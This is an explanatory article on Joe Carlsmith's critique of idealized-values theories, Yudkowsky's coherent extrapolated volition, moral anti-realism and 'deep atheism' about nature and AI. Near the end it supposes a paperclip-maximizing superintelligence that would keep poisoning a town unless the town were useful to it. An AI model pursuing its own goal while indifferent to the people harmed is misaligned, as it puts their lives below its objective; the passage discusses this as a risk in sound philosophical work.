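# Joe Carlsmith on idealized values, moral anti-realism and deep atheism

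## Background: values as what an idealized self would want

Joe Carlsmith is a philosopher who writes about ethics and the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). His 2021 essay "On the limits of idealized values" is about a popular theory that what you should value depends on what an improved version of you would value. His 2024 essay series "Otherness and control in the age of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as people across most tasks) deals largely with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Carlsmith finds in Yudkowsky's work a fundamental mistrust of nature and of bare intelligence, which he calls deep atheism.

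Both works center on questions in metaethics. Ethics in the ordinary sense is about questions such as whether eating meat is wrong. Metaethics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics* entry, is about what moral thought and talk presuppose: whether there are moral facts, where they come from, and how anyone could learn them.

Moral realism is the view that some things are good or right independently of anyone's attitudes. A realist thinks that torturing a child for fun would be wrong even in a society where everybody approved of it. Some realists think this wrongness is a natural fact, such as the fact that torture wrecks a life. Non-naturalist realists think moral facts exist over and above the natural world, so that even a complete scientific description of the torture would leave out its wrongness. Anti-realists deny that value exists independently of the attitudes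 of those who value. An anti-realist may hate the torture as much as a realist does, but does not think the hatred responds to a wrongness that would exist whether or not anyone cared.

Many anti-realists also accept the view, which goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, that reason can help us achieve our ends but can't supply them. For example, if you want to visit your sister, you can use a timetable to find the right train, but neither the timetable nor any other fact about the world can establish that you ought to want to see her.

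Together these two views create a difficulty. If nothing outside you settles what your ends should be, it is hard to see how you could be wrong about them. Yet people often think they have been wrong about what matters, and wonder whether they still are.

### Idealizing subjectivism

What Carlsmith calls idealizing subjectivism is meant to allow for such mistakes without bringing back realism. On his definition, something has intrinsic value relative to a person if and only if, and because, that person would hold certain evaluative attitudes toward it after an idealization procedure. Evaluative attitudes include desires, judgments, commitments and plans. An idealization procedure is an imagined improvement of the person, such as full information, a vivid grasp of the facts, freedom from bias, more coherence, or a very long time to reflect. Different versions of the theory use different improvements.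 "Relative to a person" means, roughly, that the value gives that person reasons to act but need not give anyone else any.

The words "and because" do much of the work. Write A for a person and A\* for the same person after idealization. Without those words, the definition comes to this:

X is valuable relative to A if and only if A\* values X.

A non-naturalist realist could accept that A\* values X exactly when X is good. This would hold if moral facts exist independently of what anyone values, and if full information includes those facts, so that A\* knows what is good and cares about it. But A\* would only be detecting the goodness, as a thermometer detects heat without producing it. The subjectivist instead holds that X is valuable relative to A because A\* values it. This leaves open whether different people's idealized selves would agree. Even if they all valued the same things, the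 view would still be subjectivist as long as their valuing explained why those things were valuable.

The theory is attractive partly because it requires no facts beyond people, their psychology and what that psychology would become under certain changes, so nobody has to explain how a brain made by evolution could detect a non-natural property. It also respects Hume's claim, since your ends come from you, and it ties what is valuable for you to what would move you. If a supposed good didn't move you even after you understood it perfectly, it would be puzzling why it should guide your conduct.

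Carlsmith, who has held something like this view as his best guess, is drawn to it mainly because it still allows error. Three of his eight examples show how different the errors can be. Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a simple robot with no consciousness, planted by mischievous aliens, and Alfred would stop caring in this way if he knew. Betty is passionate about a cause because she wants to impress a friend and fit in with her peers, and she would reject her passion if she saw that. Harriet feels a sadistic desire for a co-worker to fail and suffer, and wishes she did not.

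Alfred is wrong about a fact in the world. Betty is missing a fact about herself, but learning it is not enough. She also has to disown a passion with that sort of origin. Harriet may not be missing any fact, so the theory has to give one of her attitudes priority over another. A subjectivist who appeals only to present desires would have trouble saying that any of the three is making a mistake, but an idealizing subjectivist can say that all of them are. The theory also fits how people deliberate, since asking "What would I think if I weren't so angry?" is a small idealization.

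Defining values as what an idealized self would want has an obvious drawback. Someone who wanted above all to maximize suffering, and who would still want it after any amount of reflection, would be making no mistake by their own standards. Carlsmith accepts that this follows. His own objection is that it's unclear whether any idealization procedure has the authority to settle what you should value.

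Philosophers had proposed theories like this long before. In 1952 Roderick Firth analysed moral judgments in terms of how an ideal observer would react, someone who knows all the non-moral facts, imagines them vividly, and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent. Firth's observer is the same for everyone, whereas full-information theories give each person their own idealized self. Richard Brandt, in 1979, counted a desire as rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. In 1986 Peter Railton refined the approach by defining your good as what a fully informed version of you would want *you*, in your actual position, to want. The refinement matters because a self who knows everything doesn't need a map but might want you to carry one. Railton regarded his theory as a form of realism, because facts about what an informed self would want are natural facts. Philosophers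 have long disputed which of these theories count as realism, and the dispute comes up again with Yudkowsky.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky came to idealization from an engineering problem. If people could build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, and could make it pursue a chosen goal, what should the goal be? In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the superintelligence should act on what humanity would want if it knew more and had reflected further. The proposal is now usually known as CEV.

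Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision but not his *volition*, Yudkowsky's word for the sense in which Fred wants box B. Here Fred lacks only one fact. But suppose he is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and the question is what the code of a powerful AI should look like. To answer, he would have to spend years learning and would drop many of his people's beliefs, and he might become unrecognizable to his present self. Yudkowsky uses three rough measures for how far such an extrapolation can go wrong. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is, *muddle* is how far it contradicts itself, and *distance* is how hard it would be to explain to the present person.

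CEV extrapolates the values of all living people in this way. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had "grown up farther together", so it would model them arguing with and influencing one another instead of each deciding alone. It would also leave out any desire that people would not want it to consider.

Another clause, about our wish if we "were more the people we wished we were", appeals to our aspirations. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve because he hates him, but rationalizes the decision by saying that Steve is a danger to others. Fred also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and he hopes to outgrow his hatred. An extrapolated Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition. This is Harriet's case on a larger scale. Yudkowsky distinguishes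 the *human*, which is what we are, from the *humane*, which is what we, being human, wish we were.

Where people's extrapolated wishes conflict, CEV considers how strong and clear those wishes are as well as how many people share them, so a firm, settled preference in 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one in 60 percent. Where the outcome depends on choices that humanity has not yet made, the AI should leave the options open. It should also need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. Yudkowsky imagines an 80 percent probability that our distant future selves would place enormous value on cheesecake for reasons we cannot grasp. This might justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but not filling everyone's life with them. If human wishes turned out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, the system should fail visibly and safely.

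Within two days, Yudkowsky had revised some of this, deciding that the rules about weighing agreement described a nice place to live but did not necessarily belong in the starting program. He meant CEV to be only an "initial dynamic", a first process whose output might be an instruction to replace it with something quite different. He wanted it to be replaceable because he distrusted anyone, himself included, who would write a list of moral principles into a superintelligence. People once regarded slavery as normal, and he saw no reason to think his own generation was free of similar blind spots.

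CEV is a proposal about what to build, and a person could support it because it seems fair, without holding any view about the nature of value. Yudkowsky did hold such a view, and wrote in the same text that the best he could do was to take the reply he would give if he knew more, thought faster and were more the person he wished he were, and "call it the right answer".

Yudkowsky has since become much more cautious about using CEV as a target for real AI systems. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later article on a website where he explained ideas about AI alignment, presents it as something to try only with extreme confidence in one's ability to align an AI with a complicated goal. The first powerful AI should carry out a limited task, and CEV might come second. Where people disagree about something like pizza toppings, the AI can simply not intervene. If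 a method of extrapolation finds no agreement even on not being turned into paperclips, the method is probably at fault. A harder case is one in which 90 percent of people, however well one extrapolates them, would choose a world where they could own artificial sapient beings as slaves. As a safeguard, Yudkowsky suggests extrapolating the project's contributors separately and giving them a single yes-or-no vote on the result.

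Yudkowsky went further in a 2023 note about a "parliamentary" way of combining people's wishes, which Arbital had pointed to. In this method, due to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, representatives of different views bargain, and if they fail to agree, a lottery makes one of them dictator. Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing that the lottery gives bargaining power to people who want to harm others. Suppose 1 percent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. For everyone else, the lottery is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is slightly worse than nothing. The 1 percent can therefore demand the entire future in return for not doing harm. Yudkowsky agreed that this rules out the lottery as a starting point, and added that anyone who could not reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself,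 was not smart enough to implement CEV. He thought unenhanced humans probably should not attempt it anyway, even with a long time to deliberate.

### What Yudkowsky means by "right"

Yudkowsky set out the theory of morality that goes with CEV in a series of blog posts in 2008. The easiest introduction is his parable *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008). An imaginary species cares most about sorting pebbles into correct heaps, though none of its members can say what makes a heap correct. An ancient leader declared a heap of 91 correct, but later generations saw that it was not. Two countries fought a war over heaps of 1,957 until a philosopher placed a heap of 103 next to a heap of 19, and even the heap's defenders conceded. The pebble-sorters have not worked out that the correct heaps are the prime numbers, and that 91 is 7 × 13 and 1,957 is 19 × 103.

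The pebble-sorters are about to build an AI, and most of them are not worried. They reason that smarter creatures have always made better heaps, so a superintelligence would see that a heap of 8 is incorrect and never build one. The machine could factor 8 instantly, but its intelligence would not make it care whether a heap was prime. Yudkowsky thinks people who expect a superintelligence to discover morality and then obey it are making the same mistake.

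The parable also counts against relativism. Some of the pebble-sorters' philosophers argue that opinion about heaps has only changed with fashion, but they are wrong, because 91 is not prime and the people who scattered heaps of 91 were correcting an error. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Meaning of Right*, gives human morality the same structure. On this account, "right", as humans use it, refers to a huge computation that covers whether everyone survived, whether people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and much else that nobody could write down. It also includes the arguments that would sway us if we heard them, so our present values can fall short of it. Events can be right without having any extra substance attached to them, just as seventeen objects leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, although no physicist would find the remainder among their parts.

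Suppose someone slips you a pill that makes you want to kill people. Yudkowsky holds that killing would still be wrong, whereas a crude subjectivism implies that it would become right for you. On his view, the word "right" as you use it today refers to the computation you have now, and by that computation killing is wrong, whatever you would think after taking the pill. His view also differs from a simple version of idealizing subjectivism, on which the drugged person's idealized attitudes might set a new standard for that person.

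Yudkowsky's readers have disagreed ever since about whether his account is a form of moral realism. Those who say it is point out that, on his account, moral claims are true or false, believing something is right does not make it right, and any perfect reasoner who understood the word "right" would have to agree about what it applies to. Yudkowsky rejects the label "relativist" and sincerely says that humans are better than pebble-sorters. Those who say it isn't realism argue that "right" names this computation rather than another because human brains happen to run it. The pebble-sorters have their own word, which guides their lives just as firmly, and nothing in the universe makes one word superior to the other. On this reading, "right" is what philosophers call a rigid designator, a word that keeps naming the same thing even when we talk about imaginary situations. "Water" names H₂O even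 in a story where the lakes contain something else, although we first attached the word to whatever was in our lakes. Similarly, our attitudes determine what "right" names, and the word then keeps naming the same thing.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about words, but the sceptical readers have the stronger case if realism means that goodness doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes. Ruling out the pill shows only that what is right would stay the same if our attitudes changed, not that our attitudes had no part in choosing the standard, and Yudkowsky says they did. He also says that no argument could move every possible mind, and that an AI bent on making paperclips would be unmoved by the case for sparing a child. Carlsmith therefore treats the view as a kind of anti-realism. Yudkowsky adds that our present values approximate an ideal morality only "to whatever extent such an extrapolation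 is coherent".

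## Carlsmith's case against idealized values as an authority

Idealization is easy for some imaginary agents. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) describes Clippy, a robot whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips" into a "utility function slot", the part of its design that holds its goal. You could make Clippy far better informed and far more intelligent, then read the slot to check that it still wanted paperclips. But this would be a pointless way to find out what Clippy values, since you could have read the slot at the start.

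Carlsmith assumes that people have no such slot, although he allows that this may be an important point of dispute. Their beliefs, desires and habits of thought are a tangle, which an idealization procedure has to turn into something that does the job of Clippy's slot. You can't choose the procedure by insisting that it leave your values unchanged, because on this theory your values are whatever the procedure produces. You can't choose it for its accuracy either, because there is no independent truth for it to get right. Yet some procedures are obviously bad, such as one that rewires your brain until you want above all to eat bricks.

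The philosopher David Enoch made a related argument in 2005. According to the summary in Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), Enoch compares desires to a watch. You charge the battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch, so a weak battery can make the watch wrong. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery would be no defect. Likewise, if your desires make things good for you, it is unclear why anyone should improve them before consulting them. Enoch concludes that subjectivists must rely on actual desires, which give hopeless results, unless they assume an independent good for the improved desires to detect. Enoch asks why a subjectivist would idealize at all, while Carlsmith is more concerned with which idealization should count.

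### Galaxy Joe and the egoist novel

Carlsmith thinks a fully informed mind, one able to hold all the relevant facts, would be closer to a god than to a person who had read and travelled more. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" shows him his ideal world, in which light bounces in complicated patterns between tiny mirrored machines, computing something for which humans have no concept. Galaxy Joe says it's kind of like happiness, tries an analogy with abstract jazz, and admits it probably isn't conscious.

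Carlsmith imagines that he can create either the world galaxy Joe favors or one full of happy puppies playing in the grass. Galaxy Joe warns him that choosing the puppies would be a ridiculous mistake. If the procedure that produced galaxy Joe was the right one, the warning is correct by idealizing subjectivism's definition. Otherwise, galaxy Joe is an alien who used to be human. Carlsmith can't tell whether the procedure was the right one, and he isn't sure that there is an answer.

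The problem also comes up on a smaller scale. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or bad logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists, and you, an altruist, learn that it would do the same to you. If your idealized self has read it, you may have had reason to put yourself first all along. If not, a defender of idealized values has to explain why a self with full information wouldn't have read it. You can already predict that you would approve of the novel's influence after reading it, but you can't infer from that whether it would give you insight or brainwash you.

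One test, which Carlsmith credits to Carl Shulman, is whether the persuasion would have worked whatever its content. A pattern of pixels that could convince you of anything would fail. But love of your home town also fails, since you would have loved another town if you had grown up there, and the novel passes, because it persuades through its content. In science, we distrust persuasion that works for any content because it doesn't track the truth, but an anti-realist can't give that reason when the persuasion is about values.

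### Letting the facts choose the procedure

Carlsmith considers three things that might determine the choice of procedure: the facts alone, your present attitudes, or your idealized ones. Full information is the best candidate for a procedure that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes. One reason to favor it is that it prevents mistakes about means, as when Alfred takes a robot to the park to make a puppy happy. Another is that someone who knew everything would have no reason to wait before deciding, because they would have nothing left to learn.

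Carlsmith has some sympathy with both reasons, but he points out that of his eight examples, only Alfred's is straightforwardly a mistake about means. In another, Giovanni believes that it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is fine to buy a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and that there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases. He has to give up one of these beliefs, and more facts about suits and children may not tell him which. If Hume was right that ordinary knowledge can't supply your ends or settle conflicts between them, perfect knowledge can't either.

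The order in which you learn things might also affect your idealized values. In ordinary life, you might meet someone who loves the Stoics, move to another state with her, and read Seneca while living among libertarians. If a fully informed Joe who read a certain book early would want different things from one who read it late, full information doesn't pick out a single set of values. One reader of the essay added that the setting for reflection could matter, because people often come to care about morality through urgent problems such as poverty or illness. A self that reflects for ages while the world is on pause has no urgent problems to attend to, and so may form a different moral identity.

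Carlsmith also doubts whether a galaxy-sized mind should have any authority over the creature it came from. If you were deciding whether to put down your dog Fido, it would be strange to consult a version of him that had become all-knowing. Carlsmith calls this worry hazy, and it is weaker than his others, because a person, unlike a dog, can want to understand more and can trust a better-informed self for that reason.

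Theorists who see that information isn't enough usually add other improvements, such as empathy, vivid imagination or calm. These can be attractive in particular cases. For example, Ernesto is trapped by a boulder and will die unless he cuts off his own hand. If he could think dispassionately, he would want himself to do it. But no fact about the world establishes that people judge value better when they are calm than when they are emotional. Reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting your principles and your intuitions about cases until they fit together, has the same problem, because someone has to decide how much a simple principle should count against a strong intuition. Scientists may prefer simple theories because the truth is often simple, but an anti-realist can't give that reason for preferring simple moral principles, since on their view there is no independent moral truth.

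Sobel defends full information without relying on an independent good. A desire based on a false picture of something is in a sense not a desire for that thing as it is. Someone testing which ice cream you like best might clean your palate between flavors and vary the order, without any view about which flavor you ought to like best. The procedure aims at accuracy about what each flavor is like, which is an ordinary fact. This is a good answer to Enoch's watch example, though Enoch rejects the defense in his reply, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. The philosopher Dale Dorsey has since argued that subjectivism does demand idealized attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists think.

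However, Sobel's defense leaves most of Carlsmith's problem unsolved. An accurate picture of every option would correct Alfred, but Giovanni could have such a picture and still hold three conflicting beliefs. Sobel also argued in 1994 that nobody could have an accurate picture of every option. To compare all your possible first kisses, you would have to experience them, but after a few you could no longer experience one as someone who had never been kissed. Connie Rosati, David Velleman and Don Loeb raised similar doubts about whether one mind could take in all the lives a person might lead. Sobel still thinks informed-desire theories are the most plausible accounts of well-being, but does not claim to have resolved these difficulties.

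This means that CEV's phrases "knew more" and "thought faster" don't specify a single extrapolation. Yudkowsky allowed for some of this with his measures of *spread* and *muddle* and his demand that the system fail safely. These are sensible engineering precautions, but they are less help to a theory that says the result of the extrapolation makes something right.

### Letting your present attitudes choose

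You might instead use the procedure you actually favor. CEV does this in part, through its clause about the people we wish we were. But people are often torn about what sort of person to become and how to think about it. Telling them to resolve this by their favorite method is like telling a group that can't agree on a voting system to vote on it using the best one. Carlsmith suspects that defenders of this approach imagine each of us as already running a program for working out our values, which only needs to finish. He thinks this is at least a bold interpretation of how people behave. What Bob would decide about how to reflect might depend on the weather or on what he had for breakfast.

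It is also unclear why second-order desires, or desires about one's own desires, should take priority. Most of us would side with Harriet's wish over her sadism, but both are desires, and a theory that bases value on desires must include a reason to follow one and eliminate the other. As Sobel notes, Michael Smith made a similar complaint in 1994 about theories that rely on second-order desires instead of whichever desire is stronger. Yudkowsky faces the same difficulty when he lets Fred's hope of outgrowing his hatred settle whether to kill Steve. Most readers will agree with Yudkowsky, but probably because they disapprove of murder rather than because Fred's hope is a second-order desire.

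Carlsmith also objects that if your present wishes determine how you should reflect, those wishes can never be mistaken. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006), a blog post in favor of idealization, rejects the simplest kind of relativism on similar grounds. If disapproving of something were enough to make it wrong for you, you would already be as morally discerning as you could be, and there would be no point in reflecting. Letting your present wishes determine the procedure makes you infallible in the same way about how to reflect. In practice, people do question their methods, and you may start to doubt your favored way of reflecting if it would make you abandon something you cherish. Yudkowsky likewise doubts any extrapolation that fails to rule out turning people into paperclips.

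Rosati proposed a compromise in 1996. As Sobel describes it, her "two-tier" theory counts what you would want under the conditions you find authoritative when you are sober and aware. This rules out a drunk person's preferences. But a sober person can still be torn about how to reflect, and requiring sobriety and awareness is itself a small idealization that somebody had to choose.

### Letting your idealized attitudes choose

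It is circular to reject a bad procedure on the grounds that you wouldn't want it if you were more idealized, because this appeals to an idealized self to decide which self counts as idealized. You could avoid the circle by accepting any procedure whose result approves of it, but a bad procedure could easily produce that approval. If someone brainwashed you into caring only about paperclips, they could probably also make you grateful for it. You would look back on the brainwashing as the moment you realized what matters, because it led you to pursue the paperclips you now cared about.

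Carlsmith tries stopping the circle at a definite point. Suppose your values are what ten copies of you would conclude after a thousand years. Another ten copies must endorse each step of the reasoning after thinking about it for a thousand years. He then asks why not use a hundred copies, or a billion years, or add a third group to check the second. Any limit could leave in a mistake that a longer process would have caught.

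Here the output of idealization has to *constitute* what is valuable for you, so an arbitrary limit on the process makes your values arbitrary too. The limit would not matter much if the aim were only to find someone wiser to consult, because you can trust a doctor without believing that no better doctor is possible. Carlsmith draws this distinction himself, and it is important for CEV, which can be read as either a theory of what "right" means or a plan for a machine.

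The objection applies fully to CEV as a theory, but CEV as a plan can withstand much of it. In a discussion of the essay, one reader suggested that we improve ourselves in small steps, with each version of ourselves approving the next, and Carlsmith agreed that deferring to such a process would be reasonable. The reader thought the process would be most useful at the beginning, while we were removing obvious dangers, and that the hard questions would then return.

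Someone has to decide how the first extrapolation works. That is a judgment about values, and Yudkowsky wanted programmers to make as few such judgments as possible. He hoped CEV could replace itself with something better, but a bad first version might choose a bad successor and approve of it. The final yes-or-no vote by the project's contributors doesn't solve the problem either, because Yudkowsky would extrapolate the contributors too.

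### If the idealized selves mostly agree

None of this would matter much if every reasonable procedure led a given person to roughly the same values. Carlsmith says this might happen and would be convenient, but he gives little reason to expect it. Anyone who accepts Hume's view should doubt it, since on that view a fully informed person could value almost anything. Even agreement might not be reassuring, because, as Carlsmith imagines, an idea could be so infectious that it takes over every version of himself on the way to full information.

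Some people nevertheless think it is safe to bet on convergence. If the procedures converge, you would miss out by clinging to your present convictions, and if they don't, no outcome is better than another, so you lose nothing by deferring. Lukas Gloor, who has written a series of essays on moral anti-realism, objected in a comment under Carlsmith's essay that this argument works only for people whose values are still largely undefined. If you already have firm convictions, you could give up something worth fighting for to get the somewhat arbitrary result of a procedure you don't understand.

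Gloor is right about the second half of the bet. Without convergence, the outcomes count equally only for someone who doesn't already prefer one of them, and an altruist deciding whether to read the egoist novel already has a preference. Gloor thinks people with convictions can keep reflecting by choosing cautious procedures that fill in what they are unsure about and leave the rest alone. Carlsmith found this plausible and added that people who are very unsure of their values might reasonably be cautious as well.

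Another response is to accept some vagueness, as we do with baldness. Some people are bald, although nobody can say exactly how many hairs make the difference. Carlsmith finds it unlikely that many of his possible idealized selves would want to maximize helium, eat as many bricks as possible or torture cats. If none of the plausible ones would, he would be making a mistake by devoting his life to any of these, even if those selves disagreed about galaxy Joe's light machines. Similarly, people who can't agree on a voting system may all reject one under which everybody loses horribly.

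This limited agreement is probably the most useful thing idealization can provide, and it fits Yudkowsky's original rule that preventing an outcome should take less agreement than bringing it about. But it doesn't help where reasonable versions of you would disagree, as they might about the novel. You could average their values or let them bargain, but then you would have to choose a method for doing so.

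### Choosing a standard for yourself

Carlsmith concludes that many idealizing subjectivists want a substitute for realism that lets them keep treating each choice as an attempt to match a standard, but with a less mysterious account of where the standard comes from. He thinks this can go wrong even in ideal conditions. Suppose that you should do whatever you would do with full information, and that you now have full information. You ask what you should do, and the answer is whatever you would do. But you are trying to do what you should, so you have to ask again. If you only ever try to conform to a standard, you will keep asking forever. You can escape by simply choosing, or by basing the theory on desires, which arise without a decision.

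He calls this attitude passive and contrasts it with an active one. He takes these terms from the philosopher Ruth Chang, though he says he may mean something different by them. In *What is it to be a Rational Agent?* (2021), Chang uses "Passivist View" for the orthodox idea that all our reasons are given to us and that being rational consists in recognizing them and responding well. Her alternative, the "Activist View", is that we also create some of our reasons by an act of will. In *Three Dogmas of Normativity*, she traces the orthodox idea to an assumption that facts about reasons and values are fundamentally like other facts.

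Suppose your being good with numbers is a reason to become an accountant. This might be because accounting is a good career for someone like you, or because you want to spend your days with numbers. Chang counts both explanations as passive, since you can't make a career good or create a desire by willing it. If someone offered you a million dollars to want to eat a saucer of mud for its own sake, you couldn't make yourself want to. But your talent might also be a reason because of something you have willed, and in that case you created the reason.

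In Carlsmith's version, you choose whether to give your idealized selves any authority. A friend of his was distressed that his idealized self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replies that the friend doesn't have to accept that self's values. He can treat the fact that he would become a Voldemort under certain conditions as one more fact about himself, and respond by rejecting both the Voldemort and the parts of himself that would produce one. He could do this even if every idealization procedure led to the same Voldemort.

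Idealized selves can still give advice. Carlsmith sometimes imagines a ghost of himself that can go anywhere in space and time and watch how things would have turned out differently. He trusts it partly because it is not much cleverer than he is. He then lets the ghost make copies, meet anyone who has lived or could live, and build a civilization, which eventually reports back on what it values. If he treats the report as the definition of his own values, he has to worry again about whether another ghost civilization would have reported something else. He can instead treat the ghosts as advisers, listening closely at first and becoming more wary as they turn into something he can't understand. In a 2023 interview, *Joe Carlsmith on navigating serious philosophical confusion* by Wiblin, Rodriguez and Harris, he describes a similar attitude to his life, saying that he wants to understand what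 he is and to choose it "with a sense of agency and ownership".

This alternative is weakest in its account of the choice itself. If the choice creates the standard, it can't violate that standard, so Carlsmith calls it "infallible" in a sense. But choosing between the puppies and galaxy Joe's world feels like something you could get wrong. If you can't, the choice seems no different from picking one of two identical bales of hay. Carlsmith admits he has no worked-out answer, and says only that the two cases must differ somehow, because you aren't indifferent between the options in an important choice, as you are with the bales.

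Chang mentions the objections that created reasons would be arbitrary and could justify murder, and refers readers to her other papers for replies. In the version she favors, created reasons exist alongside reasons grounded in external values, which we don't control. Those values help her answer the objections, but an anti-realist like Carlsmith can't appeal to them. Chang also denies that existentialists believe in created reasons, because on the standard reading they don't believe in reasons at all. Carlsmith, however, describes his view as closer to existentialism than to "realism-lite".

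A commenter named Richard questioned whether the choice needs to avoid being arbitrary. He wrote that we start from instincts and desires we didn't choose and have nothing else to work from. He also thought "infallible" was the wrong word, as it would be for someone's taste in food, because at some level it no longer makes sense to call anything correct or incorrect. Carlsmith accepted much of this but still wanted to explain why choosing a career feels different from choosing a bale of hay. He said that if he chose the puppies, he would hope he wasn't making a giant mistake.

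Part of that worry could be about facts, such as whether the puppies would be happy. The rest is probably a fear of betraying something he already cares about, which would make the choice less arbitrary. The friend who rejects his Voldemort self presumably cares about the people Voldemort would kill. But then he is judging the ideal self by his present concerns, which can conflict and which, as Carlsmith argued earlier, have no special authority over one another. Carlsmith can accept this, since he thinks nothing else could settle the conflict for us. But he can then no longer count as errors some of the cases that made idealization attractive. Alfred is still wrong about his puppy, but Harriet is undecided about what to value until she takes sides between her cruelty and her wish to be rid of it, so she can't yet be wrong about it.

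## Deep atheism, AI risk and whether human values converge

If nothing outside us settles what we should value, we also have no guarantee that the world will be good by our standards. Carlsmith's January 2024 essay *Deep atheism and AI risk* describes how Yudkowsky responds to this. Carlsmith recalls Timothy Treadwell, who lived among grizzly bears and trusted them until one ate him. The film director Werner Herzog thought Treadwell had failed to take seriously the "overwhelming indifference of Nature", and Carlsmith sees an outlook similar to Herzog's in Yudkowsky.

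Shallow atheism is Carlsmith's term for disbelief in an all-powerful, all-knowing and wholly good God. A deep atheist also mistrusts nature and bare intelligence, meaning intelligence apart from the goals it serves. A shallow atheist might stop believing in God but still assume that nature, science or their own community will take care of them. Yudkowsky makes no such assumption. He lost confidence in the sanity of his Orthodox Jewish parents, and he thinks nobody starts to grow as a rationalist without such a loss. He was furious when his brother Yehuda died at nineteen, but he did not call the universe evil, because he thought no mind had allowed the death.

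Carlsmith borrows the Chinese terms *yin*, for receiving and letting go, and *yang*, for acting and controlling. People who believe in a good God can be quite yin, since they have someone to rely on. Deep atheism pushes people toward yang, because if nobody is looking after you, you have to look after yourself. But deep atheists are still yin about belief, in that they try to take in the world exactly as it is.

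One of Yudkowsky's examples of nature's indifference is a beetle experiment by Michael Wade. Some biologists had hoped that predators would evolve to limit their own breeding to avoid running out of prey. When Wade selected beetles for small populations, Yudkowsky says, the adults adapted by eating eggs and larvae, especially female larvae. Carlsmith looked up Wade's paper and found that these beetles were on average less cannibalistic than the unselected ones. A reader then pointed out that the small populations varied widely. Some were more cannibalistic than the unselected beetles, while others developed slowly or had fewer young. The reader also couldn't find anything about female larvae. Yudkowsky had overstated the result, but selection did produce small populations in several ways, and nothing prevented cannibalism from being one of them.

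### Why expect indifference

Carlsmith reconstructs the reasoning behind deep atheism in three steps, beginning with shallow atheism. If a perfect God had made everything, whatever exists would be fundamentally good, even if you couldn't see how. Without such a God, the fact that something exists is no reason to think it is good.

The next step is to let evidence, not hope, guide belief. Carlsmith uses the term "scout mindset" for the motivation to see things as they are, not as you wish they were. A scout may still conclude that the world is good, but can't rule out a horrible possibility just because it is horrible.

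The last step is about priors, the probabilities you assign before looking at the evidence. If any of a million people might have committed a murder, you would need a lot of evidence before you even focused on one of them. Carlsmith suggests that being good is similarly a particular way for something to be. Most arrangements of atoms aren't cars, and most aren't good either. Being bad is also a particular way to be, so before you look, any given thing is probably blank, meaning neither good nor bad.

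Carlsmith says this is far from a rigorous argument, and that the prior depends on your ethics. Someone shaking a box of sand should expect to be disappointed if only a sandcastle would be good, but pleased if anything except a sandcastle would do. Yudkowsky is closer to the first position, because what he wants is much more specific. Someone who thinks that "good" means only "no suffering" is in the second, since most arrangements of matter don't suffer and an empty universe would count as good. In this sense, Carlsmith says, an ethics focused on suffering is the optimistic one, at least before you consider the suffering in the actual world.

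Evidence can also overturn a prior very quickly. Most people aren't called Joe, but you would believe Carlsmith if he told you that was his name. He therefore separates a structural point, that reality could be as bad as your evidence allows and wishing won't change it, from the empirical question of what deserves trust. Yudkowsky tends to conflate the two, and often treats people who are more trusting than he is as if they must be reasoning badly. But someone trying to see the world accurately could look at the evidence and find that their parents are sane and their civilization is competent.

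The structural point doesn't justify constant vigilance either. Carlsmith cites Kaj Sotala's observation that vigilance uses up resources, so the possibility of danger isn't enough to make it worthwhile. If your parents say something is safe, checking makes sense only if you expect to do better than they did. Carlsmith finds Yudkowsky most persuasive about death and less so about which people and institutions are competent. This seems right, because a wasp larva eating a caterpillar alive is good evidence about nature but not about whether your doctor is competent.

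One reader objected that trust and distrust are social emotions, so mistrusting nature means treating it as a person. This may be a fair criticism of some of Yudkowsky's angrier passages, but the argument from priors is only that you shouldn't expect things to be good without evidence, which doesn't depend on any emotion. Another reader, who reviewed the essay about two years later, doubted that arguments are what make people deep atheists, and thought most people wouldn't benefit from trying to believe in deep atheism.

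### From nature to AI

Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to master the world, but he doesn't expect its intelligence to determine what it wants to do with the world. Carlsmith connects this to Hume's claim that reason can't supply our ends. Intelligence can lead you to give up a goal, but only because the goal conflicts with something else you already care about.

A machine that wants only paperclips could become much more intelligent without coming to care about anything new, like the AI in the pebble-sorters' parable. If it learns that a river will flood its factory, it will move the factory. But learning that the factory is poisoning a town gives it no reason to stop, unless the town is useful to it.

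Yudkowsky does trust human values to some extent. They evolved while people lived among friends, lovers and children, so it is no coincidence that people value friendship and love and can find them nearby. An AI would get its values differently, and Yudkowsky believes that a future that did not inherit human values in detail would contain almost nothing worthwhile.

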